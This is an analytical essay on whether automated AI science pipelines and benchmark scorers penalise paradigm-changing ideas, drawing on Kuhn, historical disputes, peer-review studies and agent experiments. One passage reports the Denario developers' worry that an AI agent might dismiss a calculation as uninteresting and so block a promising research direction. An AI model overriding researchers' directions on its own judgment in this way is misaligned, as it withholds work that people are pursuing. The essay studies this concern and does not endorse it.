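Feyerabend's model counts against the recognition claim, the view that no standard of the time could identify a good reframing. But it also shows that a fixed benchmark can omit tests that only a new theory gives people a reason to run. Until the kinetic theory was available, nobody had a reason to treat the drift of suspended particles as a test of thermodynamics, so a benchmark written in 1900 would probably have left it out. A pipeline can avoid this problem if it allows new tests to be defined for each idea. The AI Scientist does this to some extent, since its language model defines metrics after generating an idea.

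Feyerabend concluded that scientists should welcome incommensurable alternatives, because they can find some tests of an established theory only with the help of a rival. He also attacked the rule that a new theory must explain everything the old one explained and more, because he thought it would make revolutionary advances impossible to justify. A pipeline that accepts a change only if no existing test result gets worse follows nearly the same rule, so it would reject a new paradigm over any Kuhn loss that the tests cover.

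### How much a strict cut removes

Strict selection can turn a modest bias into near-total exclusion, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose that a scorer gives conventional ideas an average score of 0 and reframings, which are rare, an average of −1. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the pipeline keeps everything above 1.645, the top 5% of conventional ideas pass. A reframing has to score 2.645 above the average for reframings, and only about 0.4% do, which is a twelvefold disadvantage. After two such cuts with independent scores, the disadvantage is about 150-fold.

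In a batch of 10,000 ideas that includes 100 reframings, a single cut would keep about 495 conventional ideas and, on average, 0.4 reframings. In two batches out of three, the cut would remove every reframing.

If the reframings have a spread of 2 and still average −1, about 9% of them pass, which is a higher share than for conventional ideas.

| Conventional ideas kept | Reframings kept if their spread is 1 | Reframings kept if their spread is 2 |
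|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 5% |

If the spreads are equal, a stricter cut increases the disadvantage of reframings. If reframings have the wider spread, a stricter cut can turn their disadvantage into an advantage. For a gap d between the averages and a cut at t > 0, reframings survive more often than conventional ideas when their spread is greater than 1 + d/t. With the 5% cut, this threshold is about 1.6.

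A wide spread might arise because some reframings do very well on one criterion, as Newton's theory did on prediction. It might also arise because reviewers disagree about strange ideas, and then it matters whether the pipeline averages its reviews. Suppose the spread of 2 (a variance of 4) combines a variance of 1 from real differences between reframings with a variance of 3 from disagreement between reviewers. Suppose also that reviewers agree about conventional ideas. Averaging five reviews reduces the variance from disagreement to 0.6 and the total to 1.6, a spread of about 1.26. The share of reframings that survive then falls from 9% to just under 2%. Averaging makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes the lucky high scores that were getting reframings through. The reframings with those scores would have been no better than the others, but they would have been tested.

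The 150-fold figure holds only if the scores are independent. If a second scorer repeats the first one's scores, it removes nothing further and the disadvantage stays twelvefold. Pipelines that use the same language model for several checks probably fall between these two figures.

So the conclusion in step 5 depends on facts about scores that researchers can measure but can't derive from Kuhn's philosophy: the gap in average score between reframings and conventional ideas of equal worth, the spread of scores within each group, and how closely successive scorers agree.

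### Whether faster normal science would help

Pipelines that rejected every reframing might still hasten scientific revolutions. In 1959, Kuhn presented "The Essential Tension" at a conference on identifying creative scientific talent. Some psychologists had been worrying about conformity. IAI's *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* recounts that J. P. Guilford, for example, thought mass education discouraged creative personalities. Kuhn defended tradition, arguing that research based on a settled consensus exposes the anomalies that eventually change it. According to *Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023), he credited this to the professionalism of normal science. If he was right, pipelines that do normal science faster should also find anomalies faster.

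Karl Popper objected that scientists should always try to refute their theories and never protect them. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) replies that Popper ignored Kuhn's arguments that normal science is necessary for progress. For pipelines, it matters more whether anomalies are followed up once they are found. If a pipeline runs ten times as many experiments as people do but follows up anomalies a twentieth as often, the field gets half as many leads.

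Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases. These figures are discouraging, but without a human comparison they don't show that agents are worse than people, who also set most anomalies aside. Kuhn's argument may also not apply to pipelines, because they can divide the work differently. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that the argument rests on assumptions that held for individuals working within isolated disciplines. There, the person who saw an odd result usually knew what to expect, whereas a pipeline may give the experiment to one agent and the background knowledge to another.

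Kuhn's own account has a further difficulty. *Ammonia and Phosphine in the Clouds of Venus as Potentially Biological Anomalies* (2022) points out that Kuhn wavered over whether scientists can recognise an anomaly before the new paradigm arrives. Brownian motion suggests that sometimes they can't. In such cases, dropping rival theories from a pipeline also removes the means of recognising which of its results are anomalies. The pipeline could still keep the data from odd and failed runs for someone with a different theory to examine later.

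### Could language models unsettle the standards themselves?

Step 1 assumes that pipelines inherit their standards. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models might change those standards. Denario is a multi-agent research assistant that has produced papers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience. Its developers draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's view of knowledge as a web of beliefs, any of which may be revised in response to experience. They argue that language models influence which hypotheses scientists form, and so shift what scientists consider coherent, plausible or meaningful. The models also make successful predictions without an explicit theory, which challenges the assumption that progress requires explanations people can understand. If scientists gave up that requirement, theories that reviewers now reject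 as opaque would score well, much as Newton's theory gained acceptance once physicists stopped asking what caused gravity.

This would be a revolution in how science works, but it doesn't follow that a pipeline would propose or keep a new theory in any particular field. It would also bring a large Kuhn loss. Thais and colleagues think understanding is the aim of science and prediction alone falls short of it. The developers' experience with Denario also gives the idea little support. They report that the system had difficulty proposing new research questions and spotting unexpected findings, and they worry that AI-driven research will become homogenised. They also warn that an agent might dismiss a calculation as uninteresting and so block a promising direction.

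Their more practical argument is that many researchers avoid a risky idea because it may not lead to a publication even if it works, and Denario lets people try such ideas with few resources. How much this helps reframings depends on how people use the resources they save. In the example with equal spreads, suppose that each test takes a tenth of the resources it did before. A laboratory with 10,000 ideas could then test the top half instead of the top 5%, which would include about 16 of its 100 reframings. If it instead generated 100,000 ideas and tested only the top 5%, it would run the same number of tests, but would test only about 4 of its 1,000 reframings.

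## How past revolutions scored, and whether machines can rediscover them

Old scientific disputes provide a partial test of the scoring claim. We now know which side was right, so we can ask how the best measure of the day would have ranked the two.

Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543. The obvious measure was how accurately it predicted the planets' positions, and on that it roughly tied with Ptolemy's system. Kuhn thought it was neither more accurate nor simpler than the old one. It became clearly more accurate only after Johannes Kepler replaced its circles with ellipses, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. An agent like Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the score improves, would have discarded Copernicus's original system.

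Copernicus did worse on another fair test. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly over the year against the more distant ones, but nobody could see this. His supporters answered that the stars were too far away, which was correct but must have sounded like an excuse. Even the nearest star shifts by less than one arcsecond, and the best naked-eye instruments of the time could only resolve about one arcminute, sixty times as much. Friedrich Bessel finally measured a shift in 1838. A scorer that included this test would have recorded a failed prediction for nearly three centuries.

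One standard of the day did favour Copernicus. As Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Ptolemaic astronomy rested on principles such as the perfection of circular motion. Ptolemy had departed from this principle by letting planets speed up and slow down along their circles, and Copernicus restored uniform motion. A scorer that rewarded uniform circular motion would have picked the right theory for the wrong reason, and would then have marked down Kepler's version, which got the predictions right.

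### Einstein, Lorentz and the choice of tie-breaker

In the late nineteenth century, physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through it and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving bodies shorten in their direction of travel by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which would hide the effect. At the Earth's orbital speed, this would shorten the planet's diameter by about six centimetres. In 1905 Einstein derived the same factor without an ether, assuming only that the laws of physics are the same in every uniformly moving frame and that everyone measures the same speed of light.

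As Djajadikerta says, Einstein's and Lorentz's theories explained the known data about equally well. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons seemed to refute both theories and support a rival one, and only later experiments reversed that conclusion. A scorer would have needed something besides data to choose Einstein's theory. It was simpler, since it made the ether superfluous, but Lorentz's would have seemed more plausible at a time when Lord Kelvin considered the ether the one thing in physics whose existence was certain.

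*The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes scoring a theory by counting its conflicts with accepted principles, and applies this score to general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravitation. The result depends on which principles are taken as settled. Under those of special relativity, Newton's gravity has at least two conflicts and Einstein's has almost none. Under those of physics around 1900, the ranking reverses. The paper recommends using the most secure principles validated so far. That works for 1915, but in 1905 the principles that looked most secure were Newton's.

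Still, a demand for consistency sometimes produces new concepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) looks at eight new concepts that went into the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Its method, which adds a concept only when measurements require one, accounts for two of them. No measurement at the time required four of the others. For example, physicists introduced the property called colour because an observed particle would otherwise have broken the rules for its type, and the charm quark so that certain unwanted processes would cancel out. Confirmation came years or decades later. A benchmark of existing data would have given these ideas no credit, but a check of mathematical consistency, as distinct from agreement with what physicists already believed, would have rewarded them.

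### Farr's missing column

William Farr's cholera records also produced a near-tie, fitting bad water about as well as bad air as the cause of the disease. In 1854 the physician John Snow broke the tie with a new variable, the company that supplied each household's water. He compared households in the same parts of London that bought water from two companies. One company drew its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Far more people died in the houses that the first company supplied. Farr's office helped collect the figures, and Farr later accepted that water spread the disease.

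Both sides were trying to explain the same deaths, so nobody had to change the standard of success in this case. An agent that could send somebody to ask about the water supply might have found the answer, but a better score on Farr's old table would have proved little. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, a position paper, argues that when data contain many stand-ins for the real causes, many incompatible mechanisms fit the data almost equally well.

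In all three disputes, then, a score for predictions would have been closer to neutral than to biased against the new idea. A neutral score is still a problem in a pipeline that pursues only its top few ideas.

### Neural networks and ImageNet

Neural networks are the best counterexample to the claim that existing metrics reject reframings. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many machine-learning researchers switched from them to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the move locally rational because support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time.

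In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the programs then had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each new photograph belonged to. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The year before, the winning error rate had fallen by only about two percentage points. Within a few years, nearly everyone working on image recognition used neural networks.

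The neural network's win contradicts the argument from incommensurability, because other people had designed the contest and older methods had been leading it. Neural networks also brought a Kuhn loss, since researchers gave up features that they had designed by hand and could explain, along with some of the mathematical guarantees of support vector machines. The contest measured only errors, so this loss did not affect the network's score. Newton's theory was judged by people instead, and it took half a century to win acceptance in continental Europe.

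The change that ImageNet rewarded doesn't seem to have been a full revolution, because the goal of labelling pictures correctly stayed the same. The example shows that a fixed benchmark can reward a radical change in concepts and methods if the new approach does better at the old task, but it offers no evidence about ideas that make the old task look pointless.

The earlier benchmarks that favoured support vector machines matter too, because scores of the same kind gave opposite verdicts ten years apart. The networks needed more data and faster computers. A toy model with invented numbers shows how that can reverse a ranking. Let *n* be the number of training examples, and let the error rates be

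old method: 0.20 + n^(−1/2)

new method: 0.05 + 2n^(−1/4).

| Training examples | Old method's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 11% |

The new method overtakes the old one at about 27,000 examples. A benchmark with 10,000 would reject it, and rerunning the test on the same examples wouldn't help. But between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the new method's error falls by 16 points and the old one's by only 2, so a score based on the trend would give a reason to keep the new method. Some trends flatten out, though, so such a score would also keep methods that never overtake the old one.

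Neural networks survived years of low scores because a few researchers kept working on them. The same happened in machine translation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that neural approaches existed by 1997, but statistical ones dominated until about 2014, when computers, data and training methods had improved enough. They conclude that the benchmarks delayed neural translation but did not prevent it. The delay could have become permanent if a pipeline had deleted low-scoring ideas and no researchers had kept working on them.

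### The benchmark and hardware lotteries

From the late 1980s, American funders, above all the defence research agency DARPA, asked AI researchers to compete on shared datasets with held-out tests and automatic scoring. Lotfi and colleagues draw on a 2024 history by Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who describe this benchmarking as a way around old arguments about what intelligence is. Benchmarks made progress easy to compare, but they also tied an idea's value to the chosen tasks. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues called this the "benchmark lottery" in 2021, because a different choice of tasks can change which method ranks first.

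Sara Hooker described a similar effect in 2020, the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks benefited because graphics processors, developed for drawing images, turned out to be good at training them. Automated pipelines face a strict form of this lottery. The AI Scientist gives each experimental attempt at most an hour on existing hardware, so an idea that needs a different kind of chip, or a week of computation, fails whatever its merits.

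Lotfi and colleagues call the resulting penalty an "exaptation tax", after the biologists' term for a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. One of their examples is backpropagation, the method for training neural networks. Its mathematical core appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which was about rounding errors and did not mention neural networks, so no AI benchmark could have rewarded it. They also argue that a newcomer has to introduce an idea and, at the same time, beat rivals that others have spent years tuning.

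They acknowledge the obvious objection that nobody can observe the lost ideas and that every example they give eventually succeeded. They answer that conservationists also protect species without knowing which ones will matter. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it doesn't tell anyone how much to spend, and it is weakened by the fact that most strange ideas are mistaken. Human judgement also complicates their story. In 2014 a reviewer thought that the first paper on generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference. The conference accepted the paper even though it did not claim that its images beat those of rival methods.

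All the cases so far are remembered as revolutions that succeeded. If scorers had permanently suppressed nine out of ten good reframings, the history books would contain only the tenth. They also mostly omit the bad reframings that scorers rightly rejected. So the cases show that a good metric can tie, mislead or succeed, but not how often each happens. Estimating those rates would require a sample of ideas chosen when they were proposed, including those that later failed.

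### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Experiments avoid some of this hindsight because researchers can give a machine the evidence and watch what it does. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated solar systems (ten million of them, according to Djajadikerta), and it learned to predict orbits accurately. They then asked whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics.

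*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a method it calls an inductive bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so the way a learner fills in the rest reveals what it tends to assume. The researchers repeatedly fitted the network to small artificial datasets consistent with Newton's mechanics and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that had learned the mechanics should extrapolate in line with it, but this one didn't. Djajadikerta describes what it had learned as a patchwork of statistical regularities with no representation of gravity.

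The experiment is good evidence that a system can score highly on prediction without finding the underlying law, as Ptolemy's astronomers had already shown. It is weaker evidence about whether machines can find laws, because the network was trained only to predict positions. Programs that search for short equations are better at finding laws. One of them, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 test equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but it worked from clean data, and people had already chosen the variables, which was the hard part for Farr.

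Shalyt and colleagues argue that physicists went from predicting patterns to formulas such as Kepler's laws and then to general principles, whereas prominent AI systems have gone from finding formulas to predicting without them. They attribute this to what people have chosen to build. They also argue that an anomaly can throw a theory with stated assumptions into crisis, but in a predictor without such assumptions it is only an error to reduce through more training.

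Letting an idea supply its own test carries the opposite risk, that an empty idea will pass. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* considers simplified models of complex systems, where a common test checks whether the simplified variables can predict their own future. A model that turns every state into zero predicts perfectly, because zero always stays zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. When the model also had to preserve quantities the experimenters had specified in advance, it failed on all 129. A pipeline that accepts new standards therefore needs some fixed requirement from outside the idea, or it will accept reframings that pass only because their own tests are trivial.

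### Coding agents and a known answer

Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether coding agents could rediscover a measurement that particle physicists already know. The agents had a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and had to find out whether the arrival times of photons can distinguish muons from electrons. One good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a sharp angle, so its earliest photons arrive close together. An electron sets off a compact shower whose light spreads over about ten nanoseconds. At 10 metres, the fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

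Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts. None of the five agents given only the question found a time-based measure that held up across distances, while all five given the formula reproduced the result. Another prompt included a false claim about which particle had the larger early fraction, and all five agents rejected it after looking at their data.

The most revealing prompt required the agents to follow five steps, including one in which they challenged their own conclusions. All five agents computed some version of the early fraction, but four used windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, which mix the early bunch with later light. Their version separated the particles only slightly better than chance, so they dropped it. This is a small-scale example of the scoring problem, since the four agents had a rough form of the right idea and gave it up because a single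 parameter, the time window, made it score badly.

Bad measures also scored well. Three of the agents that had only the question tried a window proportional to the length of each event. At 10 metres it gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres both figures were 0.51. A scorer that tested only the shorter distance would have accepted the measure along with a wrong explanation of it. Eulig found a right-looking result with faulty reasoning behind it in 4 of the 20 episodes, and in 3 of 8 further episodes with two other models. (The ICML abstract of the same paper gives 4 of 8.)

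With samples this small, an agent that succeeded 45% of the time would still fail all five attempts about one time in twenty. Finding this measure is also normal science, since it takes current physics for granted. If agents have trouble here, they will probably have more trouble with reframings, though an agent that is bad at one kind of puzzle might still ask a good new question.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* separates proposing from judging more cleanly. In one of its artificial worlds, the data contain a hidden term, sin 3x. When the experimenters gave the system's filter the true term, that term accounted for 97% of the hidden structure, compared with 68% for the near miss sin 2.9x. But the model that proposed terms never proposed sin 3x, only others such as sin πx and sin 3.7x, so a better filter would not have helped.

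### Models that have not read the answer

Most historical tests of language models are unreliable because the training data includes accounts of past revolutions such as Einstein's. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how much this matters, in one of the few experiments on judging ideas. It gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival accounts and asked which account in each pair reinterpreted the existing picture. Two pairs were invented and three came from history: Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, dark energy and the rival suggestion that dust dims distant supernovae, and quasicrystals and Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but in only 48% with the names disguised, about the same as guessing.

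The score for relativity stayed at 100% even with the names disguised, because its formula is recognizable. Excluding relativity, the score with disguised names was about 35%. The paper interprets this as the model recalling rather than judging. But the model also got 83% of the invented pairs right when their names were visible, and it could not have read about those. Meaningful names may simply help it follow an argument. The task also tests only part of what a scorer does, because the model had to identify which account was the reinterpretation, not which one deserved more work.

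A cleaner approach is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions and discoveries, and repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They do not report trying this, but they did test talkie on programming, which did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few examples in the language Python, talkie wrote some correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples.

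At this level of ability, a failure to find relativity would be weak evidence, but a success would be strong evidence if no later knowledge had leaked into the model. Such leaks are hard to prevent. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War, and its developers used modern Claude models in the later stages of training. Language is another handicap, since much of the physics that Einstein read was in German.

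Michael Hla's GPT-1905 seems well suited to the dispute between Einstein and Lorentz because its training text stops just before 1905, so it covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. Suppose it wrote down Einstein's two postulates once in a million attempts. The experimenters would recognise them immediately because they know the answer. A pipeline running in 1905 would have had to pick them out from the other 999,999 attempts without knowing the answer. Rediscovery tests of this kind therefore measure whether a model can propose the right idea, while the experimenters use hindsight to judge it.

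Models trained only on text from before a set date could also judge ideas. The simplest score is how poorly a model predicts a text, measured in bits per byte. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that its model needs 1.24 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text, a rise of 30%. But the rise is 42% for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. New names, topics and styles probably account for much of the rise. This score would penalize both relativity and nonsense for being unexpected.

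A fairer test would use a scorer trained on what scientists of its time valued. *SciTBERT* (2026) provides a starting point, with a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained from scratch on papers, patents and web text available by the end of that year. Researchers could train the 2015 model to predict which papers reviewers accepted or later researchers cited, using only records up to 2015, and then have it rank the papers of the next two years. They could then compare the ranks of papers that went on to change their fields with those of conventional papers that proved equally useful.

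## Whether human reviewers and citation counts penalise novel work

Developers build automated scorers from human judgements of science, or check them against those judgements, so if reviewers and citing authors mark down unusual work, the scorers probably will too. We can't tell from the famous scientific revolutions how often people mark down such work, but studies of peer review give better evidence because some include rejected proposals and manuscripts.

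### Atypicality and disruption

Nobody can read a million papers and rate their novelty, so researchers usually calculate it from reference lists or keywords. Atypicality, which Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced in 2013, asks how unusual a paper's pairings of cited journals are. For each pair of journals in a reference list, researchers count how often the existing literature cites the two together and compare that with what random pairing would produce:

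z = (actual count − expected count) / standard deviation of the random counts.

If two journals appear together 40 times when chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of 20, the pairing's z-score is −3, which makes it unusual. A paper's novelty is measured by the 10th percentile of its z-scores, which reflects its most unusual pairings, and its conventionality by the median. A paper can score high on both if most of its pairings are routine and a few are very unusual.

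The disruption index uses the papers that come afterwards. It asks whether they cite a work in place of the sources it built on:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite only the focal work, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to +1, when every later paper cites only the focal work. The table shows the calculation for an invented paper with 40 citations.

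| Situation | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Twice as many later papers cite only the old sources | 30 | 10 | 120 | 0.125 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second row illustrates the main criticism. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that the index has a bounded numerator and an unbounded denominator. As scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists, R grows and the index drifts towards zero, even if nobody treats the focal work any differently. Reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half-century, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that this growth and changes in citation habits distort the reported decline in science's disruptiveness.

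Missing data can distort the index even more. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that a paper with no recorded references automatically gets the maximum score of 1. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity listed no references, so it would get this score, but so would any trivial paper whose references a database had failed to record. Researchers have proposed many variants of the index to fix such problems. Nobody knows how much signal any of them contains, because nobody knows which citations reflect a real intellectual debt.

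### Judging ideas before and after the results

The clearest evidence of a penalty for novelty comes from a grant competition. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school on a call for research ideas about endocrine disease, which drew 150 short proposals. They recruited 142 of the school's most published scientists and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Proposers and evaluators did not know each other's identities. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles.

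Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals would score 2.67 points below the least novel ones that were alike in other measured respects. This is about one standard deviation of the scores, the same gap that produced the twelvefold disadvantage in the earlier toy calculation. Evaluators' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, so a wider spread did not offset the gap. The penalty applied mostly to the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

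The size of the penalty is uncertain, though. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, all for the 72 proposals from inside the university. It also depends heavily on controls for the topic, the proposer's publication record and the format of the proposal. Without any controls, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That kind of comparison is the right one for the scoring claim because the claim is about ideas of equal worth. But a publication record is a poor measure of an idea's worth. Boudreau and colleagues found that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, which they take as evidence that unmeasured flaws in the novel proposals don't explain it. They still can't rule out that very novel proposals have lower expected value.

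Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant evaluators did. They did not penalise novelty noticeably more, although that estimate is imprecise. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers penalise novelty to defend their field's standards, because specialists would then be expected to penalise it most. Boudreau and colleagues instead think that evaluators misread very new ideas because they interpret them through what they already know. If so, adding more reviewers would not correct the misreading.

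Journals, however, seem to favour novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed confidential review files from 49 journals, covering 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 journals in the physical sciences. They measured novelty and conventionality by how atypical the combinations of journals in each manuscript's reference list were. On average, the journals accepted 32% of manuscripts. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjusting for conventionality and other features.

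Editors did much of this selecting. They sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the difference was 14.5 points. Reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty across the pooled journals, although reviewers for the physical science journals favoured it. A 2021 draft of the same study, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, reports that editors at the top journal preferred novel manuscripts even among those of similar quality. An automated reviewer trained only on reviewers' reports would miss the editors' preference, but one trained on final decisions might learn it.

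But the same journals rewarded conventionality more than novelty. They accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth (*Cell* was an exception and preferred less conventional papers). The statistical model adds the two effects together, so a manuscript in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for conventionality has an acceptance rate 14 points below one with the reverse profile. The journals were much more receptive to papers with a few unusual pairings among otherwise familiar references than to papers that were unusual throughout, as some reframings might be.

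The result does not contradict the penalty in the grant competition, because the grant reviewers had only an idea to judge, while the journals had finished results. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) argues that review before the results discourages risky work and review afterwards encourages it. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being right, and an experiment then produces a result that is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 69%, so the same reviewer could reject the proposal and accept the paper without any change in taste.

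Pipelines contain both kinds of review. A model that ranks untested ideas does the job of a grant reviewer, and one that grades the finished paper does the job of a journal reviewer, so the early ranking deserves more suspicion. Boudreau and colleagues cite a finding that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. Journals never see that work, so fair review there can't correct for bias against it at the funding stage.

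Novel papers may also face longer delays even when journals accept them. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) summarises an analysis of about 700,000 publications, which found that more novel papers took longer to get from submission to publication.

### Rejected papers and slow citations

Editors' mistakes may be another sign of bias. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts, and that other journals later published 757 of the rejected ones. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited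 manuscripts, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

Chance could easily produce this result. The journals accepted 62 of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published, or about 8%. If they had picked those 62 at random, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them about a third of the time. The editors were good at telling ordinary papers apart but no better than chance at spotting the top 14, even though publication in a famous journal should itself attract citations.

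Siler and colleagues suggest that selecting for higher average quality may increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. That is plausible, but a highly cited paper is not necessarily unconventional. A large, well-run drug trial can receive thousands of citations even if its result was expected.

On average, peer reviewers' judgements correlate with later citations. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews several studies of this, including one of economics journals in which even rejected papers were cited more if reviewers had scored them higher. A developer who trains a scorer on citations still needs to know whether citations penalise novel work.

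Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied just over a million articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more credit for pairs that were harder to combine. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but their citation counts also varied more. Novel papers took longer to gain recognition. Other fields cited them more than they cited ordinary papers, but the papers' home fields did not. Novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

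The home-field result fits the idea that specialists judge by standards that a novel paper doesn't meet. But a paper that joins the literature of two fields also has potential readers in both, so some extra citations from the second field would follow from how the measure works. The delay is harder to attribute to the measure, and it matters for reward models. Suppose a conventional paper has 20 citations after three years and 30 after fifteen, while a novel one has 10 after three years and 60 after fifteen. A model trained on three-year counts would learn to score the conventional paper higher.

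Training on fifteen-year citation counts would correct this bias against papers that gain citations slowly, but the model would be out of date. In 2026 it could learn only from papers published by 2011, the year before a neural network won the ImageNet contest. Because citation counts vary more for novel papers, a pipeline that predicted the chance of an exceptionally high count, instead of the average, would rate them more favourably.

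### Ideas that nobody submits

Review files contain only work that people chose to submit. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

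After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Non-collaborators' output of papers in the top 1% for long-run citations increased by about 38%. The extra papers addressed the subfield's mainstream topics but drew on other literature. Papers by non-collaborators that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, but those that cited work from it did not increase.

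Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge famous scientists in their own fields. Azoulay and colleagues don't think the stars had been using their power to block rivals. Fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Gatekeeping did matter in some subfields, since fewer newcomers arrived when the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

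An AI agent has no career to protect, so a living star scientist need not deter it from proposing ideas. But if the model that scores those ideas was trained on submitted work, it had few examples of the papers that a star's presence discouraged outsiders from submitting, so it had little chance to learn that such papers are often good.

Azoulay and colleagues describe all this as happening within normal science. They point out that earlier researchers tested whether established scientists are slower to accept changes of paradigm, and found little support for the idea. They suggest that scientists have too much to lose by resisting a real paradigm shift once it has emerged. That may be true, but it doesn't help an idea that a scorer removes before anybody has developed it.

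### Unusual combinations and reframings

Whether reviewers appear to penalise or reward novel work, and by how much, depends heavily on how one defines novelty. Among the manuscripts Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, those that cited a few very unusual pairs of journals did better than average. Those whose typical pairing was unusual did worse, as did those that cited a wide range of journals, with acceptance about 4.6 points lower for each standard deviation of breadth.

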